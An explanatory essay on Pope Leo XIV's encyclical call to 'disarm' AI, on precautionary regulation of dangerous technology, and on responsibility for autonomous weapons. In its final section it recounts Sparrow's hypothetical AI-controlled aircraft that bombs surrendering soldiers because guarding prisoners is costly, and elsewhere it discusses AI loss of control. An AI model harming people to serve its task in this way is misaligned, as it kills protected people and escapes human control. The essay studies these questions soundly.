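# The case for governing AI as a dangerous technology, and the call to disarm it

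## What does the call to disarm AI mean?

The call to "disarm" artificial intelligence (AI) comes from *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), an encyclical on AI by Pope Leo XIV. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers, and presented it at the Vatican ten days later. JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* describes encyclicals as among the most significant teaching documents a pope can issue, with authoritative guidance on political, social or ethical questions.

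The phrase soon came to stand for a wider position, that governments should restrain what armies, companies and officials do with AI without giving the technology up. That position overlaps with a largely secular argument that AI is a dangerous technology, the kind that governments regulate more strictly than ordinary products through measures such as licences, bans on some uses and proof of safety in advance. People also confuse this position with the demand that developers stop building more capable systems. Much of Leo's vocabulary comes from Catholic teaching, but most of his claims about AI concern power and responsibility, and readers can assess them without sharing his faith.

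Leo himself gave the word "disarm" its prominence. In *Disarm*, a commentary for the Catholic site Aleteia, Esparza (2026) picked out five uses of it in the encyclical. The three that concern AI are all in paragraph 110. Of the other two, one concerns the words people use about each other, and the other concerns the peace of Christ, which Leo had called "unarmed and disarming" on the day of his election. *Magnifica Humanitas*, a short summary of the encyclical by the Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, mentions disarming words but not disarming AI.

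At the presentation on 25 May, by contrast, the word was central. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), Leo XIV said he had listened to engineers, politicians, parents and teachers, and was troubled to hear of weapons systems that hardly anyone could govern and algorithms that deny people healthcare, work or security based on prejudiced data. This convinced him that "artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed". His reasons therefore included civilian uses of AI as well as weapons from the start. He granted that "disarmed" was a strong word and said he had chosen it to attract attention and awaken consciences. He also said that disarming "is not enough. We must build." Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took part in the event, and Leo thanked him and accepted an invitation to "walk together".

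### Paragraph 110

Press coverage caused enough confusion about the call to disarm AI that a writer for the Vatican Observatory, the Holy See's astronomical institute, responded by reprinting paragraph 110 in full. The short paragraph makes five claims, some much easier to act on than others.

Leo first says that to disarm AI is to free it "from the mentality of 'armed' competition", which he describes as economic and cognitive as well as military. He means a race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets in pursuit of geopolitical or commercial dominance. He does not define "cognitive" in the paragraph, but some examples from a speech to Catholic legislators that August would fit. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, Leo XIV (2026) complained of algorithms that decide who is seen and who stays invisible, and of platforms that shape public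 discourse without accountability. In paragraph 110 he largely condemns a motive. If two companies built the same system, one to speed up medical research and the other to shut out its rivals, on a strict reading only the second would have an "armed" AI. This makes the claim hard to turn into law, because regulators can't inspect a mentality as they can a dataset and would have to infer it from conduct.

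He then rejects "the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". This reasoning is familiar from political philosophy. Being able to do something does not give anyone the right to rule other people by doing it. An engineer who can score every loan applicant in a country does not thereby gain the right to decide who gets credit. Hardly anyone in the AI industry would claim otherwise outright, so the important word is "automatically". Whoever runs a system that others depend on tends to end up setting terms for them, often without anybody having decided that this should happen. Two paragraphs earlier, Leo makes the matching factual claim that AI "tends to amplify the power of those who already possess economic resources". John Slattery, who directs an ethics centre at Duquesne University, quotes that line in the Catholic magazine Commonweal. The worry about authority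 loses most of its urgency if the claim is false. Even if it is true, Leo does not say in paragraph 110 who should govern instead.

Readers most often missed Leo's statement that "to disarm does not mean rejecting technology, but preventing it from dominating humanity." Giraud recounts in *Beyond Anti-Modernism and Techno-Optimism* that some commentators had called Leo an "anti-AI Pope" even before the encyclical appeared. The verb "disarm" was unlikely to calm them. Leo's statement is also ambiguous, because "dominating humanity" could refer to people who use AI to dominate other people or to AI systems that escape human control. The first reading is safer, since nearly everything around the statement concerns people with power, but Leo does not separate the two, and they would require quite different safeguards.

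Leo's remedy for monopoly is openness. He calls for "freeing technology from monopolistic control and opening it to discussion and debate", and for giving it back to the many human cultures and ways of life. The military metaphor fits this less well, because states disarm by taking weapons out of circulation, whereas Leo wants AI to be "welcoming and accessible", which sounds like putting it into more hands. Someone who fears that an advanced model could help a stranger make a pathogen would want fewer people to have it. The conflict is smaller if people can have a say over AI without possessing it. For example, a public body could debate and supervise a system that only a few licensed operators run. That arrangement allows for "discussion and debate" but is harder to square with "accessible", and paragraph 110 doesn't resolve the question.

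Finally, Leo holds that "merely regulating it is insufficient" because AI has become an environment in which people are immersed. For this reason he calls the task "ecological". Rules typically deal with separate acts, but an environment influences people before they act. An earlier passage in paragraph 104, which Slattery also quotes, supports this argument. In it, Leo writes that every technical tool "embodies choices and priorities through what it measures, ignores and optimizes". A hospital might forbid staff to discriminate when they use a triage system and still discriminate through it, because the designers chose to rank patients by past spending. So a law that only separates good uses from bad ones applies after some of the important decisions have been made.

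Leo still supports regulation. In the speech to legislators he repeated the encyclical's demand for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and a political system that does its job. He thinks law is necessary but not enough, and that ownership, developers' aims and users' habits must also change. He is much vaguer about these changes than about the law.

### The broad sense and the narrow sense

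In the broad sense, given in paragraph 110, disarming AI means freeing it from military, commercial and cognitive competition for dominance. In the narrow sense, it means keeping AI out of decisions to use lethal force, above all through a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person can hold either view without the other. For example, a general might support the ban and still want their country to win every other contest in AI, and a critic of technology monopolies might have no opinion on autonomous weapons.

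The narrow demand, about weapons, is older than the slogan. On 14 June 2024, Leo's predecessor, Pope Francis, told the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, that AI was an "exciting and fearsome tool" and that people should never entrust a machine with the decision to take a human life. In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on the relation between artificial and human intelligence. Its main contention, according to The Catholic Herald (2026), is that AI is an impressive product of human intelligence, but different in kind and not a rival to it. This matters for weapons because someone who thinks of AI as a product will look for the human responsible for each of its outputs.

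Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), published the day after the presentation, treated the encyclical as the latest in this series of appeals. The organisation, which campaigns against what it calls killer robots, quoted a line from Leo's passages on war about keeping lethal force under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". This reading is accurate, but it covers only one chapter of the letter and leaves out most of paragraph 110.

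Over the following months Leo did not consistently push one meaning of "disarm". In his August speech he told legislators that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely", and did not use the word. In September Leo XIV (2026) began *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* with what AI might do for medicine, food and energy. He then listed autonomous weapons among its risks, along with surveillance, manipulation, discrimination, cyberattack and the demand for energy and water.

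The narrow sense became prominent on 30 October 2026, when Leo XIV addressed a Vatican meeting of AI researchers and other experts. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). Leo's address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), presents five considerations and uses the word "disarmed" in the one on decisions that people must never delegate. Leo argued that when officials put someone on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, that person may be reduced to a piece of data, so decisions about life, liberty and force must stay under effective, informed and responsible human control. For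 this reason, he said, AI must be disarmed, and the states due to meet in Geneva in November should take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons.

He cited paragraph 110 for the word but gave a different reason for using it. In the encyclical, the problem with armed AI was the contest for dominance, whereas in October it was the loss of human control over a decision. Either problem can occur without the other. A state with no rivals or ambitions could still let a machine choose whom to shoot, and a state in an arms race could keep a person in charge of every shot. The October version also covers policing and migration, since it includes suspect lists and border databases, but he made a specific request to governments only about weapons.

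Leo was speaking ahead of weapons talks, which probably explains much of this. Diplomats can negotiate a ban on a class of weapons, but it is hard to imagine what they would propose against a "mentality". The narrow request also aligned Leo with secular allies. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) sets his words next to an August statement in which the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that the world was close to letting machines target humans autonomously and urged states to negotiate binding rules. Leo kept the broad programme in the same speech but described it in other terms. He criticised those who see AI as merely a race to win and asked that its benefits reach the people most in need. He said that perhaps the most urgent challenge was the lack of international institutions able to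 act on ethical principles that are already largely known. But someone who first heard the slogan in October could reasonably think it was about weapons.

### Disarming AI and calling it dangerous

"AI must be disarmed" and "AI is a dangerous technology" are separate claims that need different evidence. The call to disarm, in its broad sense, concerns who commands the technology and what they want from it, so the relevant evidence includes market shares, military contracts and who gets consulted. The claim of danger is about how bad the harm could be, how likely it is, and whether anyone could contain or reverse it. Supporting that claim requires evidence on accidents, misuse and failures of control. A system that ranks advertisements may be a clear case of monopoly control and threaten nobody's life, while a research model run by a well-meaning public laboratory with no competitor in sight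 could still cause a serious accident.

In his speech of 25 May, Leo compared AI to both nuclear weapons and nuclear power. He recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament and said that AI needs disarming in a similar sense, but he also said that "Like nuclear energy, it must be at the service of all". He then said "Let's not fear artificial intelligence", which is hard to reconcile with a campaign to brand AI as a menace. He added that people cannot be careless with their most powerful technical instruments, and that every great technical power needs public control. In October he went further and ranked a reliable system that serves people above an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. That is close to what an engineer or a regulator would mean by a safety requirement, but it is a statement of priorities. He did not estimate how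 likely or how large the harm might be, so the case for treating AI as dangerous needs evidence from other sources.

Two policies follow from these concerns, and people often confuse them in public debate. The first, restraint on use, means rules that forbid certain uses of AI or set conditions on them, while research and other uses continue. A ban on autonomous weapons is one example, and a rule that a human official must decide each asylum claim would be another.

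A halt on development means a pause or ban on building more capable AI systems, whatever their intended use. It would apply even to a laboratory with no customers or military contracts.

Leo demands restraint in how AI is used. In October he spoke of a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject its applications". His attack on the race for ever more powerful algorithms suggests he favors slower development, but it is not a call to stop.

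### Objections to the framing

Readers disagreed about how radical the encyclical was. Cusack noted in *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age* (2026) that the New York Times found it "disappointingly mild" while Forbes read it in almost apocalyptic terms. The objections from critics who broadly sympathise with Leo but think his account of AI itself is deficient are more useful than either verdict.

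Yuval Levin, an American political theorist, responded two days after the presentation with *Idols of the Valley*, in The New Atlantis. Leo writes that no single, comprehensive definition of AI is possible, then says that it has no body, experiences or moral conscience, feels neither joy nor pain, and does not understand what it produces. Levin finds this account "too narrow and dismissive". He also finds it too confident, since Leo declines to define AI and concedes elsewhere that even the designers have only a limited understanding of how these systems work. Levin suggests that AI is essentially a breakthrough in language. People can now direct computing power and get results in ordinary speech, and a machine that does this so well raises the question of how much human thinking is also matching words to words. He finds Leo's implied answers intuitively right, but objects that Leo assumes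 them and so invites people to underestimate the coming change.

Anna Su, a law scholar at the University of Toronto, took up Levin's criticism in The Immanent Frame's *The Pope's love letter to humanity at the dawn of AI*. She agrees that AI is "strange and uncanny" in a way the internet was not, but does not think the narrow definition is the real shortcoming. She argues that nobody can yet be expected to know everything AI can do, whereas the Church ought to know what a human being is, and she would have liked to hear more from Leo on that. Her point suggests the best reply to Levin, which is that we can say how people deserve to be treated before settling what the machine is. For example, we can judge whether one company should control the system that decides who gets a mortgage without knowing whether the system thinks.

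That reply defends the call to disarm, but it is a weaker defense of the claim that AI is dangerous, because the safeguards a system needs depend on what it can do. Leo acknowledges that AI often surpasses people in speed and computational capacity. But he also insists that machines are "tools, not persons", and a reader who stops there may not ask what happens when a tool pursues its task in ways its makers neither intended nor foresaw. Levin does not discuss the word "disarm", but his criticism applies to it here, because changing the motives of the people who compete over AI systems will not be enough if those systems come to act with little supervision.

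Slattery's objection in Commonweal is more practical. He writes that Leo "makes no distinction between generative and nongenerative AI systems". Generative systems produce text, images or video. A program that plays chess does not carry the same moral weight as Google's video generator, and neither carries as much as Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to help find military targets. Slattery also wishes Leo had mentioned the artists whose work companies used for training without payment or credit.

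Slattery supplies part of the answer himself when he defends the call to disarm as a powerful one that rejects dehumanisation and leaves room for good uses of AI. On that reading, AI should be sorted by the relation between a system and the people it affects. The October address contains a rough test for this, which is whether a decision concerns someone's life, their liberty or the use of force. The test separates the chess program from Project Maven without any technical taxonomy. It also handles general-purpose models better than Slattery's own distinction does, since the same generative model can draft a poem and summarise intelligence for an air strike. Still, he has found a real limit, because legislators have to specify which systems a rule covers and paragraph 110 gives them almost no guidance on that.

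Jacobin's *The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* (2026) complains from the left that Leo's critique of capitalism is less specific about institutions than those of earlier popes, partly because he did not consult as broadly as Francis had. Leo's October address partly answers this complaint. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight, clear accountability and remedies for people whom AI harms, but he named no existing body to perform these functions.

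Scholars have responded much more to the encyclical than to its slogan. A response from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program centres on how to orient AI to the common good. Su explains "disarm AI" in only one sentence, as discarding the mentality of domination in the pursuit of geopolitical or commercial power. Academic papers cite the encyclical, but none that is easy to find builds its argument on the word "disarm". Six months is a short time in academic publishing, so the lack of such papers is weak evidence about the idea's merit. For now, "disarm AI" is a phrase from sermons, journalism and campaigning, with no agreed technical meaning beyond what Leo gave it.

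## When does a technology need stricter rules than ordinary products?

Most products reach customers before anyone has proved them safe. If a toaster catches fire, its owner can sue, the maker can recall the model and engineers can learn from the fault. Governments treat medicines and nuclear reactors differently. A drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it sells a new medicine, even if the medicine has never hurt anyone. People who want to move AI, or some of it, into this stricter group usually rely on some version of the following argument:

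1. Some technologies can cause harm that is severe, widespread, hard to reverse and hard to foresee.
2. With these technologies, rules that wait for proven harm come too late.
3. AI, or some AI, is one of these technologies.
4. So the people who make and use it should show that it is safe before they go ahead.

The conclusion does not quite follow. Someone could accept all three premises and still think that the benefits of going ahead are worth the risk, or that no developer could ever show what the conclusion requires. The argument also needs the premise that holding the technology back would sacrifice less than it protects. Much of the philosophical dispute over precaution is about that premise.

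### Harm that nobody can undo

Each feature in the first premise makes a different part of the ordinary system fail. If the harm is severe enough, the company responsible cannot pay for it. If it is widespread, it affects people who never bought the product or agreed to the risk. If it is irreversible, there is no chance to learn from the first mistake. If nobody foresees it, insurers cannot price it. Few technologies have all of these features. Cars kill more than a million people a year, but the number of deaths is predictable, and a government that sets a speed limit too high can lower it.

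History gives the premise good support. For many years regulators disregarded the possible link between asbestos and lung disease because nobody had proved it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that by the time scientists had established the connection, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Experts can also be wrong about a danger they have studied closely. In 1954 American scientists expected a new bomb design, tested as Castle Bravo, to yield 4 to 8 megatons. They had assumed that only one of lithium's two main isotopes would add to the explosion, but both did. The yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

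The Castle Bravo story comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or global GDP falling by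 more than half for over a decade.

Bostrom's main thought experiment imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is why only nine states have them. In the imaginary world, each explosion might be no bigger than a real one, but millions of people could set one off, and some would. The danger of a technology therefore depends partly on who can get it and what they want. He also describes vulnerabilities that don't require malicious individuals: a weapon that rewards whoever strikes first, slight damage by a great many people that adds up, and an accident that careful people failed to anticipate.

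Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the urn contains no black ball. A long run of survivable inventions is some evidence that black balls are rare, but weak evidence about kinds of invention that nobody has tried yet. His remedies are harder to accept. He thinks giving up technological progress in general is hopeless and would itself be a catastrophe, and that full protection would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. A government with that power could also do severe and irreversible harm, so anyone who reasons from worst cases has to consider that one too.

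### Acting before there is proof

The best-known argument that proof comes too late is the dilemma of control, which David Collingridge (1980) set out in *The social control of technology*. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know enough about its effects to tell what needs changing. By the time they know, the economy depends on it and changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that people know too little at first because young technologies are still changing and their effects appear only as people build them into products and use them widely.

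This supports the second premise but makes the conclusion harder to defend. If some effects appear only after wide use, no developer can rule them out beforehand. A laboratory can test whether a chatbot gives a child bad advice, but not what happens to a school system after every child has relied on one for ten years.

Collingridge's own remedy was to make decisions that people could later correct or reverse, rather than to try to predict better. Suppose two hospitals buy the same AI system for reading scans, and one dismisses its radiologists. If the system turns out to be faulty, the hospital that kept its radiologists can switch it off immediately, while the other has to keep using it or stop reading scans. On this view, developers or users should have to show that they can withdraw a system, which is easier to check than whether it is safe.

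In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas gave a moral reason for acting early. He argued that people could now do things whose consequences they could not predict, and that those consequences would fall on future people who have no say. He concluded that when forecasts conflict, people should give more weight to the worse one, an approach he called the "heuristics of fear". In his view, people may gamble with what is theirs, but nobody may risk the existence of humanity in the hope of improving it. Scholars often treat the book as a foundation of the precautionary principle. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019) examines that link.

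Jonas's rule gives extra weight to the worse forecast, and the obvious objection is that anyone who systematically discounts good news will end up with false beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of precaution reply that scientists seek the truth while regulators mainly seek to avoid harm, so the two can apply different standards to the same evidence. For example, an engineer may believe that a bridge will hold 40 tonnes but post a limit of 20. The reply works, but Jonas's rule doesn't specify how much extra weight to give the worse forecast, and its practical effect depends almost entirely on that amount.

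### The precautionary principle and its paradox

The precautionary principle is the view that serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm. In the version governments agreed to in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. A stronger version, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, as does the demand that AI developers first show their systems are safe.

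The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the Rio version as sensible, even a truism. He objects to a strong version that calls for regulation of any possible threat to people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that it "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some such risk, including doing nothing. Long trials protect patients from bad drugs, but some people die waiting for good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. If the principle forbids risky action, it forbids the trials and the ban as well as the drugs and the reactors. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the dangers of a new thing more readily than the dangers of carrying on as before.

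He is right about the strong version, and his objection applies to AI. A regulator who required proof that a diagnostic system would never harm a patient would also have to require proof that the present waiting list never harms one, and nobody could prove either. But the objection is much weaker when only one option could end in disaster.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle for such cases, based on the maximin rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following John Rawls, he applied the rule only where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and would risk an unacceptable outcome by choosing otherwise. He added that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one choice leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A person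 who has no idea of the odds should take the second, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

This escapes the paradox, but Stephen Clarke, also a philosopher, objects that the principle covers far fewer cases than advocates of strong precaution want. Sunstein made a similar point when he returned to Gardiner's proposal in *‘We simply do not know’* (2024). He agreed that people should avoid a catastrophe if doing so costs almost nothing, but argued that real policies rarely cost so little. He also observed that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which philosophers had offered as good cases for maximin, now look badly out of date as examples.

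AI as a whole meets some of Gardiner's conditions but clearly fails one. The condition that the probabilities are unknown seems to hold, because Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. AI also meets the condition that some of the possible outcomes are unacceptable. It fails the condition that people care little about the gains, because almost everyone cares about health, safety and wealth, and Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary benefits in all three.

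A service that designed pathogens for anonymous customers would offer legitimate researchers very little that they could not get under supervision. Gardiner's principle therefore gives good support to limits on certain uses of AI and on who has access, but much less to stopping AI altogether. The remaining condition, that the threat be realistic, still needs evidence in each case. Jeroen Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, reports that all scholars of precaution seem to agree on this condition.

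Sunstein's later view is closer to Gardiner's than his earlier article suggests. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the odds of a catastrophe are unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise, and he names AI as a possible case.

### Expected value and the worst case

An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a government must decide whether laboratories may use an AI system that designs viruses to carry medicines into human cells. If the system is sound, it will bring $10 billion in benefits. But there is a 0.1% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would lead a laboratory to release a new disease and cause an irreversible loss of $2 trillion. The government can allow the system, forbid it, or spend a year on a study that would reveal any flaw. The delay would reduce the benefits by $1 billion.

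| Option | System is sound (99.9%) | System is flawed (0.1%) | Expected value | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow now | +10 | −2,000 | +7.99 | −2,000 |
| Forbid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study, then decide | +9 | 0 | +8.99 | 0 |

Without the study, the expected value of allowing the system is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability: 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 2,000 = 7.99. That favours allowing it. The maximin rule compares only the worst outcomes, −2,000 if the system is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden, so it favours forbidding it. The two rules disagree when the chance of a flaw is below 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. Above that, the expected value of allowing the system is negative, and both rules favour forbidding it.

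Maximin ignores the size of the benefit, so the government would have to forbid the system even if the benefit were $10 trillion. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general for reasons like this, but allows that it can make sense when nobody knows the odds. Here the government knows the odds, so, as *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* explains, a defender of worst-case reasoning must rely on a separate idea, that bad outcomes deserve more weight than their probability alone would give them.

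Maximin also depends on which worst cases people think to include. Suppose that without the system the country might lack a treatment in some future pandemic and lose $3,000 billion. Forbidding the system would then have the worse worst case, so under maximin the government should allow it, which is an example of Sunstein's paradox.

A weakness of expected value is that it requires both a probability and a value for the loss. If experts could say only that the chance of a flaw lies between 0.01% and 2%, the expected value of allowing the system would lie between +9.80 and −30.20, so the calculation would not show whether to allow it. Someone who considered the loss a thousand times worse would forbid the system at a risk of 1 in 200,000.

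The study has a higher expected value than allowing the system at once, and its worst outcome is no worse than that of a ban. It is therefore acceptable whether one judges by expected value or by the worst outcome. If the delay cost more than about $2 billion, however, expected value would again favour allowing the system at once.

The value of waiting depends even more on what the study can find. If the study caught only half of all flaws, the expected value of waiting would fall to 7.991, almost the same as that of allowing the system immediately. The worst outcome would again be −2,000, so someone following maximin would go back to the ban. Waiting has value only if people learn from it. Where Collingridge is right that effects appear only with use, they may learn more from a small trial they can stop than from another year in the laboratory.

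Rivals make waiting even harder. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1% chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled whether it would. They would have badly wanted those years, but he thinks they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would not wait.

### Which rule for which danger

Deciding that a technology needs caution does not decide what kind. As Sunstein points out, there is a possible precautionary principle for every regulatory tool, from a duty to disclose risks to an outright ban. The main tools for AI answer different features of danger:

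- Forbidden uses suit harm that is irreversible or unacceptable, where the use offers little that a safer one could not. A ban spares the regulator from estimating odds, but it works only if someone can detect violations, a familiar difficulty with weapons treaties.
- Licences suit danger that depends on the competence or honesty of the operator. The regulator can inspect the holder and withdraw the licence, so the decision to allow the technology stays reversible.
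- Limited access suits harm that many people could cause. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that nobody else would need to own the machine. For an AI model, this stops working once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with suitable computers can use to run a copy.
- Prior testing suits harm that is hard to foresee but would show up on a small scale. A tester can find out whether a model writes working malware, though not how a whole economy will adapt to it.
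- Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable care. It gives developers, who usually know most about their systems, a reason to look for dangers that regulators have not thought of. It is weakest against the worst harms, since a company cannot pay out more than it owns and no payment reverses a pandemic.

The strength of the evidence matters too. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence a duty to disclose, and still stronger evidence direct controls. This is a better guide than a single burden of proof because it lets a regulator start with light measures and tighten them as evidence comes in, but it will be too slow for a harm that arrives all at once.

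Testing and licensing also tend to assume that a system will be used once its faults are fixed. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, criticises risk regulation for trying to improve AI systems when the better question may be whether anyone should use them at all. A facial recognition system could pass every accuracy test and still let a government identify everyone at a protest.

### The release of Claude Mythos

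In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

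The fear behind the restriction was plausible, but the evidence for it was more mixed. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a Financial Times column that the paper reprinted in June 2026, describes Mythos as a glimpse of AI's power to disrupt the computer systems that almost everything else depends on. Epoch AI, an independent research group, reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much Mythos improved the ability to find those flaws in practice.

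If the trend held, the leading models would have reached the same level within about seven months. By restricting one model, Anthropic could only delay the spread of the ability, but the delay could give defenders a head start. This approach suits hacking better than pathogens, because people can repair most software but cannot recall a virus. Delay could therefore reduce the harm as well as provide information, if defenders used the time.

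Repairs to software flaws found by AI have been slow. In November 2026, five months after the general release of Fable 5, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Far more of the listed flaws were awaiting repair than had been fixed, so much of the protection still had to come from the safeguards on the models.

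Mythos is a good example of limited access followed by a conditional release, but a poorer one of a developer showing that a model is safe before releasing it, because Anthropic chose who got the model and decided when to release its successor. Anthropic sells models, so it had an interest in that decision that a licensing authority would not have shared.

### AI as such, a model or a use?

The Irish Times column treats AI itself as the danger. It compares AI with nuclear weapons and proposes an "AI disarmament treaty" between the United States and China, though it expects attempts at regulation to fail. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes nearly the opposite view of generative models and recommends regulating specific applications case by case (AEI, 2024). The essay *AI as Normal Technology* disputes any comparison of AI with exceptional dangers.

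Rules about uses are enough for most of what AI does. If a program scores loan applicants, the danger is in the scoring, which a bank supervisor can deal with. Such rules work less well when harmful and helpful uses look alike. A software owner and a thief could both ask a model to find the flaw in the same program, and they would get the same answer. In cases like this, the danger depends on what the model can do and who can use it, so rules about testing and access make more sense than a list of forbidden purposes.

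A version of the claim about AI as such is defensible, even though the claim is false of a chess program. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that each decision to deploy another AI system may add very little risk while all of them together add a great deal. She compares this to banking before the financial crisis, when banks gradually held less cash in reserve. Each could borrow from the others when it ran short, so failures did not prompt stricter rules until the whole system was fragile. A regulator who applied the precautionary principle to one AI system at a time would approve nearly every one, but a regulator who considered them all at once would probably urge caution. Vredenburgh finds nothing in the principle that determines which scope is correct.

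In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that AI far less capable than a superintelligence can cause people to lose control, even if no AI gains it. By this definition, a town whose food deliveries depend on software that nobody there can repair has already lost some control. But the researchers also say such losses have long been possible, so the definition alone cannot show that AI needs rules that other technologies do not.

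A licensing body that examines models one by one could miss this kind of danger. After the financial crisis, central banks came to rely on stress tests of how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh would like something similar for societies that depend on AI, and says the methods for measuring their vulnerability still need work.

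## Why should a machine not decide to kill?

In paragraph 198 of the encyclical, Leo says that nobody may hand "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" over to a machine. Killing is irreversible, so a rule against letting machines decide to kill cannot wait for proof of harm. But soldiers kill lawfully in every war, so irreversibility alone does not explain why a machine should not do the same. Philosophers and lawyers have argued over such rules for about twenty years, and their reasons do not all support the same policy. Some are reasons to ban autonomous weapons however accurate they become, while others would be much weaker if the machines turned out to be good enough.

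### Someone has to answer for a death

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave one of these worries its name. Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict what it will do, so nobody can hold them morally responsible for it. Society would have to accept this gap or give up such machines, and he did not think giving them up was realistic. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, thought that armies should give them up:

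1. A way of fighting is permissible only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. If an autonomous weapon does what would be a war crime in a soldier, neither its programmers, nor the officer who sent it, nor the machine can fairly answer for it.
3. So it is wrong to send such weapons to war.

The philosopher Sparrow regards the first premise as the minimum respect that armies owe an enemy. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. To support the next premise, he imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has not malfunctioned, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

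The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and they built it to learn, so its choices no longer follow from theirs. The officer ordered the mission but did not pick the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer, and if its suffering deserved sympathy, sending it to war in place of soldiers would only shift the suffering from them to the machine. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but lack the moral understanding to be held responsible for what they do.

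Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use that comparison against him. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, is plainly responsible for the killings they committed. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone not quite competent to use it, as when an adult gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home. On this view, commanders and the politicians above them remain responsible for an autonomous weapon because they chose to deploy it.

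Simpson and Müller do accept a smaller gap. Engineers build a bridge to a required degree of reliability, its "tolerance level", and nobody is to blame if a once-in-300-years flood brings it down. A weapon could likewise meet a proper standard and still kill a few civilians without anyone being at fault.

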